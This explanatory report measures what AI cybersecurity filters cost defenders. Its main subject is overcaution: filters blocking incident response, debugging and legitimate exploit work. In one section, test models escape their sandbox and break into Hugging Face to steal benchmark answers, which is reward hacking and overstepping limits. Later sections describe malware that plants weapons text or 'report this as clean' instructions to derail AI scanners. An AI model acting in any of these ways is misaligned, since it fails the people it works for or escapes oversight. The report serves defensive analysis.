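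In a Hacker News thread started by decide1000, a commenter says that Anthropic banned their new account after they sent a few messages asking for debugging help. The commenter says the main model had not refused the requests, and blames a background filter for the ban.

### What complaints can't show

Complaints show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The number of complaints depends on three things:

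complaints = users × share of users blocked × share of blocked users who complain

Only the number of complaints is public. The 30 reports from April would represent 300 people if one blocked user in ten had complained, or 300,000 if one in 10,000 had.

The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to yurukusa, The Register found two or three reports a month in mid-2025, so the April figure is at least ten times as high. Stricter filters probably explain much of the increase, since Cursor was seeing many false positives at the time. But Claude Code may also have gained users, and people who saw others complaining may have added their own reports. The count also includes complaints from outside cybersecurity, such as the ones about structural biology that SC Media mentions.

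Unhappy users are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and the people who collect their posts aren't always careful or neutral. Vaughan counts at least ten substantial GitHub reports about Codex between April and July but names only eight. One of the eight, number 12171, is probably from before April, because GitHub numbers reports in order, and number 11561 already existed on 12 February, while number 23381 dates from 19 May. yurukusa sells a monthly digest about problems with Claude Code and so benefits when people worry about them.

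Some blocks have a technical cause that has little to do with how strict the filter is. The wave in June that blocked even "hi" was probably one of these, and so was OpenAI's flagging bug in February. In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, a forum member reports seeing blocks when someone puts huge binary files (data that isn't readable text) into a prompt. All of these waste people's time, but a better classifier wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

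In other cases, the filter did what the company wanted. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the standard application for an exemption doesn't cover prohibited work such as ransomware and large-scale data theft. The rules also change. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports developers' complaints that Claude Code was blocking game work commissioned by clients, with no exemption available. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that Anthropic confirmed it had introduced the limits to prevent copying. A developer with the client's permission has good reason to object, but to the rule rather than to a filter error. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that users also said the restrictions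 stopped basic troubleshooting, and those blocks are more likely to be mistakes.

An outsider often can't tell which kind of case a complaint describes. The person whose account OpenAI closed on 21 June says their team scanned only its own systems. The forum's readers can't check this against the prompts, which OpenAI has. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* reports several similar complaints but acknowledges that it can't judge individual cases.

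yurukusa advises users to improve their reports by submitting two messages, one that passes and one that the filter blocks, along with the identification number of each blocked request. Anthropic could then look up what happened. A single pair doesn't prove what caused the block, because results can vary between attempts. In the reply about the word list, Cursor says such blocks often disappear on the second try.

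Complaints also don't cover everyone affected. People whose requests are blocked may give up or do the job by hand without telling anyone, and those whose requests went to a weaker model may never find out. The programmer who discovered the switch in February did so only because the answers felt wrong and the logs were available to check.

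## What have refusals cost defenders under attack?

An incident responder whose request is blocked may not be able to wait until the next day to try again, as a programmer usually can, because an intruder could still be inside the network. The best-documented case is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Filters stopped its security team from using the first models it tried, and the team had to finish the investigation with a different one.

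### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets users upload. The intruder ran its own code on a server by uploading a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in this process. It then collected login credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

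The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team needed to work out which credentials the intruder had touched, so they could cancel them, and to tell the actions that had done real damage from the decoys. They used AI agents to go through the log, and Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team had first tried leading models through their makers' commercial services. To analyse the log, they had to submit large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruder's communications. The providers' filters blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

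Hugging Face published a fuller technical report on 27 July, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises. The intruder had split its messages into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after recreating the key. GLM-5.2 helped to decode the messages. A team without a model that would decode the messages, or time to do it by hand, could have left many stolen passwords in use. Hugging Face also replaced credentials more widely as a precaution, which would have limited the damage from any it missed.

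The first disclosure didn't name the models that blocked Hugging Face's team. According to noze, the later report names Claude Opus and Fable, and criticizes their guardrails for treating analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 class log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, so under those rules the blocks were probably false positives. Fable 5 usually falls back to Opus 4.8, which wouldn't have helped either if that was the version of Opus the team tried.

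### How much time did the blocks cost?

Hugging Face did not say how long the filters delayed its analysis. But the company detected the break-in, had its requests blocked, switched models, analysed the log and published its disclosure in a single week. Since the disclosure came out on a Thursday, the delay can hardly have been longer than about three days, and it may have been only a few hours.

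The refusals probably didn't give the intruder more time. noze puts the intruder's last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face analyzed the full log, which suggests that it did most of the work after that action. If so, the delay left the company unsure for longer about what the intruder had taken.

Slow alarms probably harmed Hugging Face more than refusals did. According to noze, several security tools detected signs of the attack as it happened, but the system didn't connect the signs or rate them urgent enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

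Another victim might have lost much more time. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it had the staff and hardware to run one. A hospital with two IT staff would have had to choose a model, find hardware and learn to use both during an emergency. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a smaller company could manage with a smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four compact AI computers. Those are cheap for a technology company, but a hospital would still have to buy them beforehand.

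Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. It also said that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback on to the providers.

### The intruder came from OpenAI

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from a combination of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

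OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers that its public products use. The models were supposed to work in a closed environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack independently, and Redwood reports that it involved about 1,200 agents.

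This attacker had no filters because a company had turned them off for a test, while the defenders had to work with filters on. That makes the case harder to use as an argument against filters in general. In its August technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is plausible, since those safeguards are meant to detect attempts to break into another company's servers, but the claim comes from the company whose models carried out the attack.

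OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified-access programme after the attack. This was too late to help with the log analysis, but it may help in a future incident.

### What later accounts added

Hugging Face wrote of models and providers in the plural and didn't mention a nationality, but later accounts were more specific. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, describes the obstacle as one model from a leading American company, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, refers to an unnamed "third US company". Both appear to have been right about the country, because *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that the team tried first, and Anthropic, which makes them, is American.

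Cisco Talos, a security research group, wrote that Hugging Face's "primary" cloud model had refused, which delayed the response. The team had to switch models, which probably caused some delay, but the first disclosure mentioned neither a delay nor a primary model. Talos says the problem is growing and gives the Hugging Face case as its example.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further than his company's disclosure when he told Forlini that defenders can't risk having a tool refuse to analyze hostile code, or having their account flagged, in the middle of an attack. OpenAI restricts accounts after repeated flags, so the worry is reasonable, but Hugging Face hadn't reported that its account was flagged. Forlini points out that Delangue's business is built around open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them before.

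David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face's engineers had made a much narrower point about being ready for a block.

### The breach at OpenCode

On 17 October 2026, the company behind OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, announced that attackers had broken into an older system overnight. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the breach affected 1.4% of the people who use the company's online platform. Some of them had stored API keys there, which let programs use an AI service and bill the key's owner. Developers soon posted about spending alerts and charges they hadn't authorised.

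In a breach like this, every hour of delay can cost customers money, because a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. According to an unconfirmed account, AI models helped OpenCode's team respond, then refused until the team got verified access. If so, the team would have had to stop partway through an investigation it had planned around the model's help. The company's public statement covers the breach and its emails to customers, but not how the investigation went. It's impossible to say what the refusals cost without knowing which requests failed or for how long.

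### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

The Hugging Face intruder's ordinary attack commands were enough to set off the filters, so it had no need to plan for them. Cisco Talos warns that an attacker could also trigger filters on purpose to derail an investigation. Some malware authors have already tried something similar against AI scanners, which use a language model to check whether a file is malicious.

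In June 2026, as part of a campaign called Hades, attackers planted 37 malicious files across 19 packages on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download ready-made code (The Hacker News, 2026). After a programmer installed one of these packages, a small file ran every time Python started. The file downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to run a scrambled script. The script stole login keys and cloud credentials and sent them to online storage that the attackers controlled, according to OSV's vulnerability record *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026).

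According to the same record, the script in another package, gpsea, contained text about weapons of mass destruction, meant to trigger AI safety refusals. The script with the long comment that Schneier described appears to come from this campaign. If a scanner gives the file to a language model from the top, the model may refuse before reaching the malware below the comment.

ESET, a security company, found the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a script. The script was designed to download and install a program that could bring in more malware. In other recent attacks, the group had checked for standard malware-analysis tools on the victim's computer. It evidently now expects some of its targets to use AI as well.

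Attackers have tried other ways to confuse AI scanners. ESET describes a file from the wider Hades campaign with a planted instruction for any model reading it to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. In another package, the attacker repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can process at once.

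Neither ESET's article nor the analysis Schneier quotes identifies a scanner that the forbidden text defeated. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers can't write about files that nobody caught.

### Do planted comments fool AI scanners?

Cloudflare (2026) comes closest to measuring how refusals affect defenders under attack. The company runs small programs called Workers for its customers and uses AI to look for abusive ones. In March 2026, it found scripts with thousands of lines addressed to AI reviewers, claiming that the code was safe. These comments were meant to win approval rather than trigger a refusal, so the results apply only indirectly to forbidden text.

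Cloudflare took 100 scripts that it had confirmed were malicious or abusive, inserted up to 1,000 such comments into each, and had seven models judge them, making 18,400 requests in all. With twenty comments, the share of scripts caught by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%, while another cheap model's share rose from 65% to 75%. The three leading models barely changed or improved slightly. All seven did better with 1,000 comments than with twenty, probably because so many assurances looked suspicious.

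According to Cloudflare, the trick works best when comments make up less than 1% of a file. The models caught 53% of such files, compared with 67% of files with no added comments. But file length may explain much of that difference, because a few comments make up less than 1% of a script only if the script is long, and the models did badly on long scripts anyway.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Caught with no added comments | Caught with 1 comment | Caught with 20 comments |
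|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Among scripts of similar size, twenty comments lowered the share caught by at most about seven percentage points, and that seven-point drop comes from only three scripts. Hiding the malware in a very large file would help an attacker far more, and Cloudflare calls this its most significant finding.

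Refusals appear in Cloudflare's study only as a side effect. With 1,000 or more comments, two of the leading models sometimes refused or returned garbled text instead of a verdict in the required format. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its comparison of comment ratios, so those detection rates don't show how often a scanner would have ended up with no verdict. An attacker who plants forbidden text would care most about that rate.

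### What to do when the scanner gets no answer

A model's refusal to analyze a file is dangerous mainly when the rest of the system then treats the file as safe. Some scanners block a file only if the model labels it malicious, so a refusal lets the file through. ESET recommends running further checks when a model gives no answer, and not letting any single model make the final decision on whether code is safe.

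Those checks take work. In a hypothetical case, if a scanner examines 10,000 harmless packages a day, its model refuses to process 1% of them, and every refusal goes to a person, that adds 100 reviews a day. A company whose model often refuses harmless code will be tempted to let refused files through, so a filter's false positives can help attackers slip malware past a scanner.

Older detection methods can do much of this checking. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, several still work on the Hades script. Some compare a file with known patterns of malicious code, some look for the unusually random text that scrambling produces, and others examine the program's structure or watch what it does. Text about weapons doesn't trigger a refusal in any of them. The analysis describes the scanners at risk as "naive LLM-first triage systems", which feed the start of a file to a model without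 clearly marking it as untrusted.

One way for a scanner to isolate a file's text is to mark all of it as evidence to examine and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. Google Cloud similarly advises people who use AI to look for vulnerabilities to treat the code itself as untrusted input. This should help against planted commands, though not reliably, because current models don't firmly separate instructions from data. It may do little against forbidden text, because a misuse classifier outside the model also examines files and can block a passage about weapons even if the model has correctly identified it as bait.

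Removing the text is more likely to work in that case. Cloudflare recommends stripping comments from a script before the model sees it, which loses almost nothing because comments don't affect how the program runs. But a commenter on Schneier's post points out that attackers could put the text in variable names or in code that never runs. Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones. An analyst should still keep the original file, since the planted text may help link it to other attacks by the same group.

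Comments can be deleted from a script before it reaches a filter, but incident responders have less that they can safely remove. The attack commands in Hugging Face's log were the evidence, so a tool that removed everything likely to trigger a filter would have removed much of what the team needed to read.

### When a refusal points to a flaw

Defenders may also be able to learn from a block. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from the security company CrowdStrike (October 2026), introduces "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". The idea is that guardrails meant to stop a model from helping attackers can also signal issues that defenders can interpret and act on.

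Suppose a developer asks a model to review a program one function (a self-contained piece of code) at a time. The model answers normally until a filter stops it at the function that checks passwords. The filter may have reacted to the word "password", or the model may have started to describe a way around the check. The developer now has a reason to examine that function by hand.

A stopped review is stronger evidence of a flaw if the filter rarely stops reviews of sound code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of functions have a serious flaw, and that the filter stops the review of 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 functions, it would stop 80 with a flaw and 490 without one. About 14% of the stopped functions would be flawed, seven times the share among all functions. If the filter also stopped 40% of the sound functions, a stopped function would be no more likely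 to be flawed than any other.

Existing tests don't settle which of these is closer to the truth. In *CyberDualEval*, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 49% of requests to find and explain a flaw in source code, but the test used only vulnerable programs, so it can't show how often the model would decline when the code is sound. GPT-6 Astra declined 1% of these requests. Its refusals would therefore give developers very few clues that a program is flawed, but developers would much rather have an explanation of the flaw.

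If a filter stops only on flawed functions, an attacker with a copy of the same code can also use the refusals to find those functions, even though the filter withholds the details of each flaw.

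## How can the cost be measured?

Hugging Face lost a few days at most to blocked requests, and Helton waited a few days for an exemption, but these are single cases. Estimating the overall cost to security work requires knowing how often filters block legitimate requests, whose requests they block and how much harm each block does. AI companies publish some figures on how often their filters are triggered, but mostly as averages over all users.

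### What a 5% average leaves out

At launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure covers all subjects and counts every fallback, whether or not the request was harmless, so it is not a false positive rate, though people have taken it for one. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK attributes "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" to Anthropic, but says that legitimate security prompts triggered the filters much more often in their own tests. Routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, were often enough to trigger them.

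Both figures could be right. In an invented set of 10,000 sessions, 3% are security work and the filters block 60% of those:

| | Sessions | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 320 | 3.3% |
| All sessions | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The filters stop 5% of sessions overall, but they stop security sessions about 18 times as often as other sessions. *Claude Fable 5*, by the penetration-testing firm CovertSwarm, says "that 5% is the job" for anyone doing security work, while a general office worker will hardly notice it.

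An overall block rate limits how high the rate can be for a large group. If a group accounts for a fifth of all sessions, an overall rate of 5% means the filters block at most 25% of its sessions (5% ÷ 20%). But if a group accounts for less than 5% of sessions, the filters could block every one of them without pushing the overall rate above 5%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, an outside testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways. It let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5's filters blocked, and it also counted every block as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, at 75.14% with Opus's help and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Anthropic has since loosened its biology filter, so the science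 score would probably fall less now.

Programmers can face the same problem as the scientists. A chart with the article shows a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. Anthropic considers searching compiled files for flaws risky, and the filter may have misclassified the rebuilding task as that kind of search.

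### How small rates add up over an agent's steps

The calculation that turned a 0.05% block rate into about 5% of sessions also works for an agent's steps. If a filter wrongly blocks a share p of them, and each step is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false block in n steps is:

chance of a false block = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a 100-step job is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes office tasks in which a successful run typically takes 30 to 40 tool-use turns. According to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), many real workflows take hundreds of steps.

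| False blocks per step | Chance of at least one in 35 steps | In 100 steps | In 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 30% | 63% | 95% |

The loss grows faster than the length of the job if the agent has to start over after every block. If 1% of steps are blocked, a 100-step job would take about 173 steps on average, and a 300-step job about 1,900. An agent that saves its progress would avoid most of this loss.

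In practice, a conversation that has set off a filter once often does so again, so blocks aren't independent. If a filter wrongly blocks nothing in 98% of sessions but half of all steps in the other 2%, the average is still 1% per step. Only about 2% of 100-step sessions would contain a block, instead of 63%, but each of those sessions would contain about 50 blocks. Retrying, which nearly always works when blocks are independent, would fail half the time in those sessions.

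The rate of blocks per request can be the same whether a filter is a small nuisance for everyone or makes a tool unusable for a few people. A company could show the difference by publishing how many of its accounts receive half of all the blocks.

Campbell and colleagues also point out that a person whose question is blocked can reword it or do the job by hand, whereas an agent might fail silently and report that it has secured a system that is still exposed. They inferred this risk from how often models refused students' questions; they did not observe it in an agent.

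### A cost formula for one team

The cost to a security team depends on how many of its legitimate requests get stopped, what happens after each stop, and whether any of the stops come during an attack:

monthly cost = N × f × (t × w + s × e × c + a × v) + r × d × k

The values below are for an invented team of five analysts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Legitimate requests per month | 4,000 |
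| f | The team's own false positive rate | 5% |
| t | Hours lost per false positive | 0.25 |
| w | Value of an hour | $80 |
| s | Share of false positives that a weaker model answers | 60% |
| e | Extra chance that the weaker model gets the job wrong | 5% |
| c | Cost of a wrong answer | $200 |
| a | Share of false positives after which the team drops the task | 2% |
| v | Value of a dropped task, minus the cost of doing it | $500 |
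| r | Chance of a serious break-in that month | 1 in 60 |
| d | Hours that blocks add to the response | 6 |
| k | Cost of each hour of delay | $10,000 |

The filters wrongly stop 200 requests a month (4,000 × 5%), which leads to these costs:

| Cost | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 200 × 0.25 × $80 | $4,000 |
| Worse answers | 200 × 60% × 5% × $200 | $1,200 |
| Abandoned tasks | 200 × 2% × $500 | $2,000 |
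| Delay during an attack | 1/60 × 6 × $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $8,200 |

Lost time accounts for about half of the total. But the delay figure spreads the cost of one break-in over five years. In the month of the break-in, the delay costs $60,000, as much as fifteen months of lost time. If an hour of delay cost $100,000, which is conceivable for a company whose customers' stolen keys are running up charges, the average would rise to $10,000 a month, more than the other three costs combined.

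The result also depends heavily on using the team's own false positive rate. If an accountant used an average across all customers, say 0.1%, the calculated cost of lost time, worse answers and abandoned tasks would be $144 a month instead of $7,200.

Even with the right rate, the formula misses requests that people never send. An analyst who has learned to expect a block may stop asking, which lowers the measured cost even though the real cost rises. The formula also leaves out the cost of switching to another model and any harm that the filters prevent.

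### What a fallback costs

Of all these values, the loss from a weaker model's answer is the best measured. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) contains more than 1,000 long professional tasks developed with over 250 industry experts. According to The Batch, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filters handed some or all of the work to Opus 4.8.

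The filters mostly diverted science tasks, which may have been harder or easier than the rest, so we can't conclude that diversion lowered the pass rate on those tasks by 5.2 percentage points. Opus 4.8 working alone scored 15.8%, less than the pass rate on the diverted tasks. This may be because the diverted tasks were easy, or because Fable did useful work before the switch.

GPT-5.5's results offer a rough check. The Batch compares GPT-5.5's score of 23.8% with Fable's 22.8%, and GPT-5.5's score of 24.0% with Fable's result for all tasks. If the 23.8% covers only the tasks that Fable completed itself, then the diverted tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the others, and a loss of around five points is a fair estimate. However, the article's other figures are inconsistent. It reports that about 35% of tasks were refused, but Fable's overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the filters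 diverted only about 15%.

Running the same model on the same tasks with and without filters avoids the problem, and Anthropic can do this with Fable and Mythos.

| Test | Fable, normal filters | Mythos | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 5 models | 84.3% | 88.0% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5 models | 42% | 45% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 models | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |

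The scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the coding benchmark, come from a table by R&D World (2026), and the others come from Anthropic. Fable scored lower every time, but Anthropic gives each of the 5.1 scores a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 10 points.

These gaps are averages over every task, including the many that didn't trigger a filter. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those trials caused the whole 3.7-point gap, the fallback lowered their success rate by an average of about 18 percentage points (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

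Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the same benchmark, only about five points below Mythos 5, so its weaker ability doesn't explain a loss that large. The diverted tasks may have been ones that Opus is bad at, or a model may do worse when it takes over another's half-finished work. Chance could also explain part of the loss. For the invented team, replacing the 5% with 18% would raise the monthly cost of worse answers from $1,200 to $4,320, slightly more than the cost of lost time.

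The loss is probably even larger for people who write exploits professionally. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic recommended that people whose security work Fable blocks use Opus 5 with verified access, so even approved users were getting a much weaker tool for writing exploits.

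### A stricter filter, before and after

Ordinary developers also had a measurable loss in July, when Fable 5 came back with the new classifier that Anthropic had warned would flag more harmless coding and debugging. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran Fable 5 on its tasks in June and again after the return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives both sets of results. The last column shows Opus 4.8's results on the software tasks, from Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*.

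| Kind of work | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults from the records that running software produces | 69.67% | 50.33% | 43.3% |
| Building and connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% | 47.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% | – |

The result for professional services stayed flat, which suggests that the model had not become worse in general. Given this and Anthropic's warning, the classifier is the most likely cause of the 19-point drop in fault-finding.

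The scores also give a rough estimate of how many tasks the new classifier diverted. If Opus 4.8 did as well on diverted tasks as it does on the whole set, the classifier would have diverted about 73% of the fault-finding tasks that Fable had been doing itself (19.34 ÷ 26.37), but only about 14% of the building tasks. 73% seems high for routine debugging. As with Terminal-Bench, switching models halfway may have lowered the scores more than Opus's own scores would suggest.

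Fable's overall score on the software tasks fell by roughly ten points, but Fable still came first on Mercor's leaderboard, so a buyer comparing models by rank would have seen no change. Anthropic has loosened its cybersecurity filters twice since July, so the loss is probably smaller now.

### Lost time is harder to measure

In *The safety penalty*, the Cisco Talos article that discusses the Hugging Face case, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand. This manual work is the largest cost in the example above, but Bianco gives no figure for the time lost. He advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests.

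A team can collect much of this data itself. Anthropic promised, in a statement quoted by Willison, that its API would return a reason when a request was flagged. Claude Code logged a switch of models as a separate event, so testers had to search the log for it. A team that also recorded when each task began and ended could compare tasks that a filter interrupted with similar ones that ran normally. But the interrupted tasks would often be harder, and would probably have taken longer anyway.

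Asking people how much time they lost is easier but less reliable. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and they said on average that it made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. The company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since people who work faster may still have to wait for slow experiments, but outside testers also suspected that the staff's answers were too high. People who are annoyed by a block could just as easily overestimate how much time they lost.

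### Which studies would answer the question?

Four kinds of study could supply most of the missing values.

| Study | What it could measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs, split by profession | How often filters stop each group, and how unevenly | Whether the user had permission, and what the user did next |
| The same tasks with and without filters | Loss of quality | How people respond to a block |
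| A fixed set of real tasks, repeated monthly | Changes in the filters over time | New kinds of work, and blocks too rare to appear in the sample |
| Diaries kept by users | Lost time, abandoned tasks, work done by hand | Model switches that nobody noticed |

Only providers know how many requests their customers send, how many the filters block and what score each request receives. Without the total number of requests, a percentage change in blocks means little. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic applies the 60% reduction to false positives in one place and to all interventions in another. These are different measures, because interventions also include blocks that Anthropic intended. Neither has a published baseline, so the reduction could be from 50 blocks per 100 sessions to 20, or from 5 to 2.

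Providers don't know most users' professions, but they can sort sessions by type of work without having staff read them. Anthropic has a tool for this called Clio, which it used to classify how positive or negative Claude sounded in about 20,000 conversations per model on each of two products. It could use the same tool to count blocks in malware analysis, debugging or network administration. Deciding which blocks were mistakes would be harder, because neither Clio nor a human reader can verify whether a client agreed to a test.

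The measured cost also depends on which conversations are sampled. To measure how often Fable 5.1's filters block defensive searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled conversations that its monitoring probes had flagged. Such a sample would probably leave out someone like Helton, whose question about git hooks had nothing to do with searching for vulnerabilities.

Because they have the scores, providers could also compare requests just below the blocking threshold with requests just above it. The two groups would be nearly identical apart from the block. If users finished 80% of the tasks just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it, the block would probably explain the difference. The result would apply only to borderline requests, but those are the first requests a provider would allow if it raised the threshold.

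Outsiders can run a fixed set of tasks every month, as Mercor in effect did twice, but they need many tasks. Even a filter that blocked none of 300 harmless requests could have a true block rate as high as 1% on such requests, enough to interrupt most 100-step jobs. The best tasks would come from real investigations, but few companies would want to give their clients' data to an AI provider every month. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private test set on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention, which removes this obstacle for some testers.

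Anthropic has mostly had to run the tests with and without filters itself, because outsiders couldn't get Mythos 5 to compare with Fable 5. The result can also depend on how the tester scores blocked tasks. For most benchmarks in the Fable 5.1 announcement, Anthropic let an Opus model finish blocked tasks, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, it scored them as zero. The Opus score is fairer for users unless they have turned off automatic switching, in which case zero is fairer.

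A provider's log doesn't show whether an analyst, after ending a session, solved the problem by hand in ten minutes, gave up, or moved to a competitor's model. Users could record this in a diary, and matching the entries with the log would reveal switches they didn't notice. Volunteers would probably be people whom filters bother more than most, so a study should recruit whole teams.

None of these studies would capture enough real break-ins to measure delay during an attack, so a staged break-in would work better. Two similar teams could investigate the same practice break-in, one with filters and one without, while an organiser timed how long each took to find the stolen passwords. The difference across several pairs of teams would directly estimate d in the formula.

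Anthropic could get the most convincing answer by studying applicants to its Cyber Verification Program, because it already checks what work they do. It could approve a group of applicants, then loosen each person's filters on a randomly chosen date over the following month. Comparing how many tasks people completed with loosened filters and while still waiting would show how much the filters reduce this group's output, although applicants are likely to be the people whom filters obstruct most. Anyone dealing with an ongoing break-in would need their filters loosened immediately.

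## Do refusals push professionals to unfiltered models?

Critics of the filters say that American AI companies, by repeatedly blocking requests, are driving security professionals to open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. A team can run such a model on its own machines without a provider's filter. The critics' argument combines four claims: professionals use these models, they use them more than before, refusals are the reason, and the change helps or harms security. There is good evidence that some professionals use open-weight models, but much less evidence that refusals are the main reason.

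### Who has switched

Hugging Face's move to GLM-5.2 midway through an investigation is the clearest case. Most other accounts come from interviews. Antipov (2026) describes teams that turn to a local open-weight model after a cloud service refuses a request. The Russian-language article, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, draws on TechCrunch's reporting from July and cites three named people, but only one of them blames refusals for the switch.

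Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, thinks the American companies' policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as the GLM family, which they can download and use without anyone's approval. Antipov reports this as Thompson's opinion about the industry, not as an account of what his own company did.

Paolo Stagno is the chief technical officer of Crowdfense, which buys and sells unpublished software flaws. His colleagues use leading cloud models mostly for reverse engineering, and prefer to find bugs and write exploits on local systems. He says this is because an unpublished flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and Crowdfense doesn't want the details to leave its own infrastructure. The company would presumably keep this work in-house even without filters.

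Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, explains that it is hard to confirm a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, because the flaw may be unreachable in practice or exist only in a rare configuration. This is a good argument against blocking exploit work, but it isn't evidence that anyone has switched models.

Antipov also mentions an employee of a smartphone component maker without verified access. The employee says the model stops as soon as it detects a security task, which makes it almost useless for finding bugs. The filters hardly affect other researchers, because they use AI only to prepare, for instance to explain unfamiliar code, and look for the flaw themselves.

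Security vendors are also making it easier to change models. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), some now build products that send a request to another model when the first declines it, and some host open-weight models themselves. In July, 15 vendors founded the Agentic SOC Alliance (a SOC, or security operations centre, watches an organisation's systems for attacks). The alliance proposes keeping a customer's data and rules separate from the AI model so that vendors can easily replace the model.

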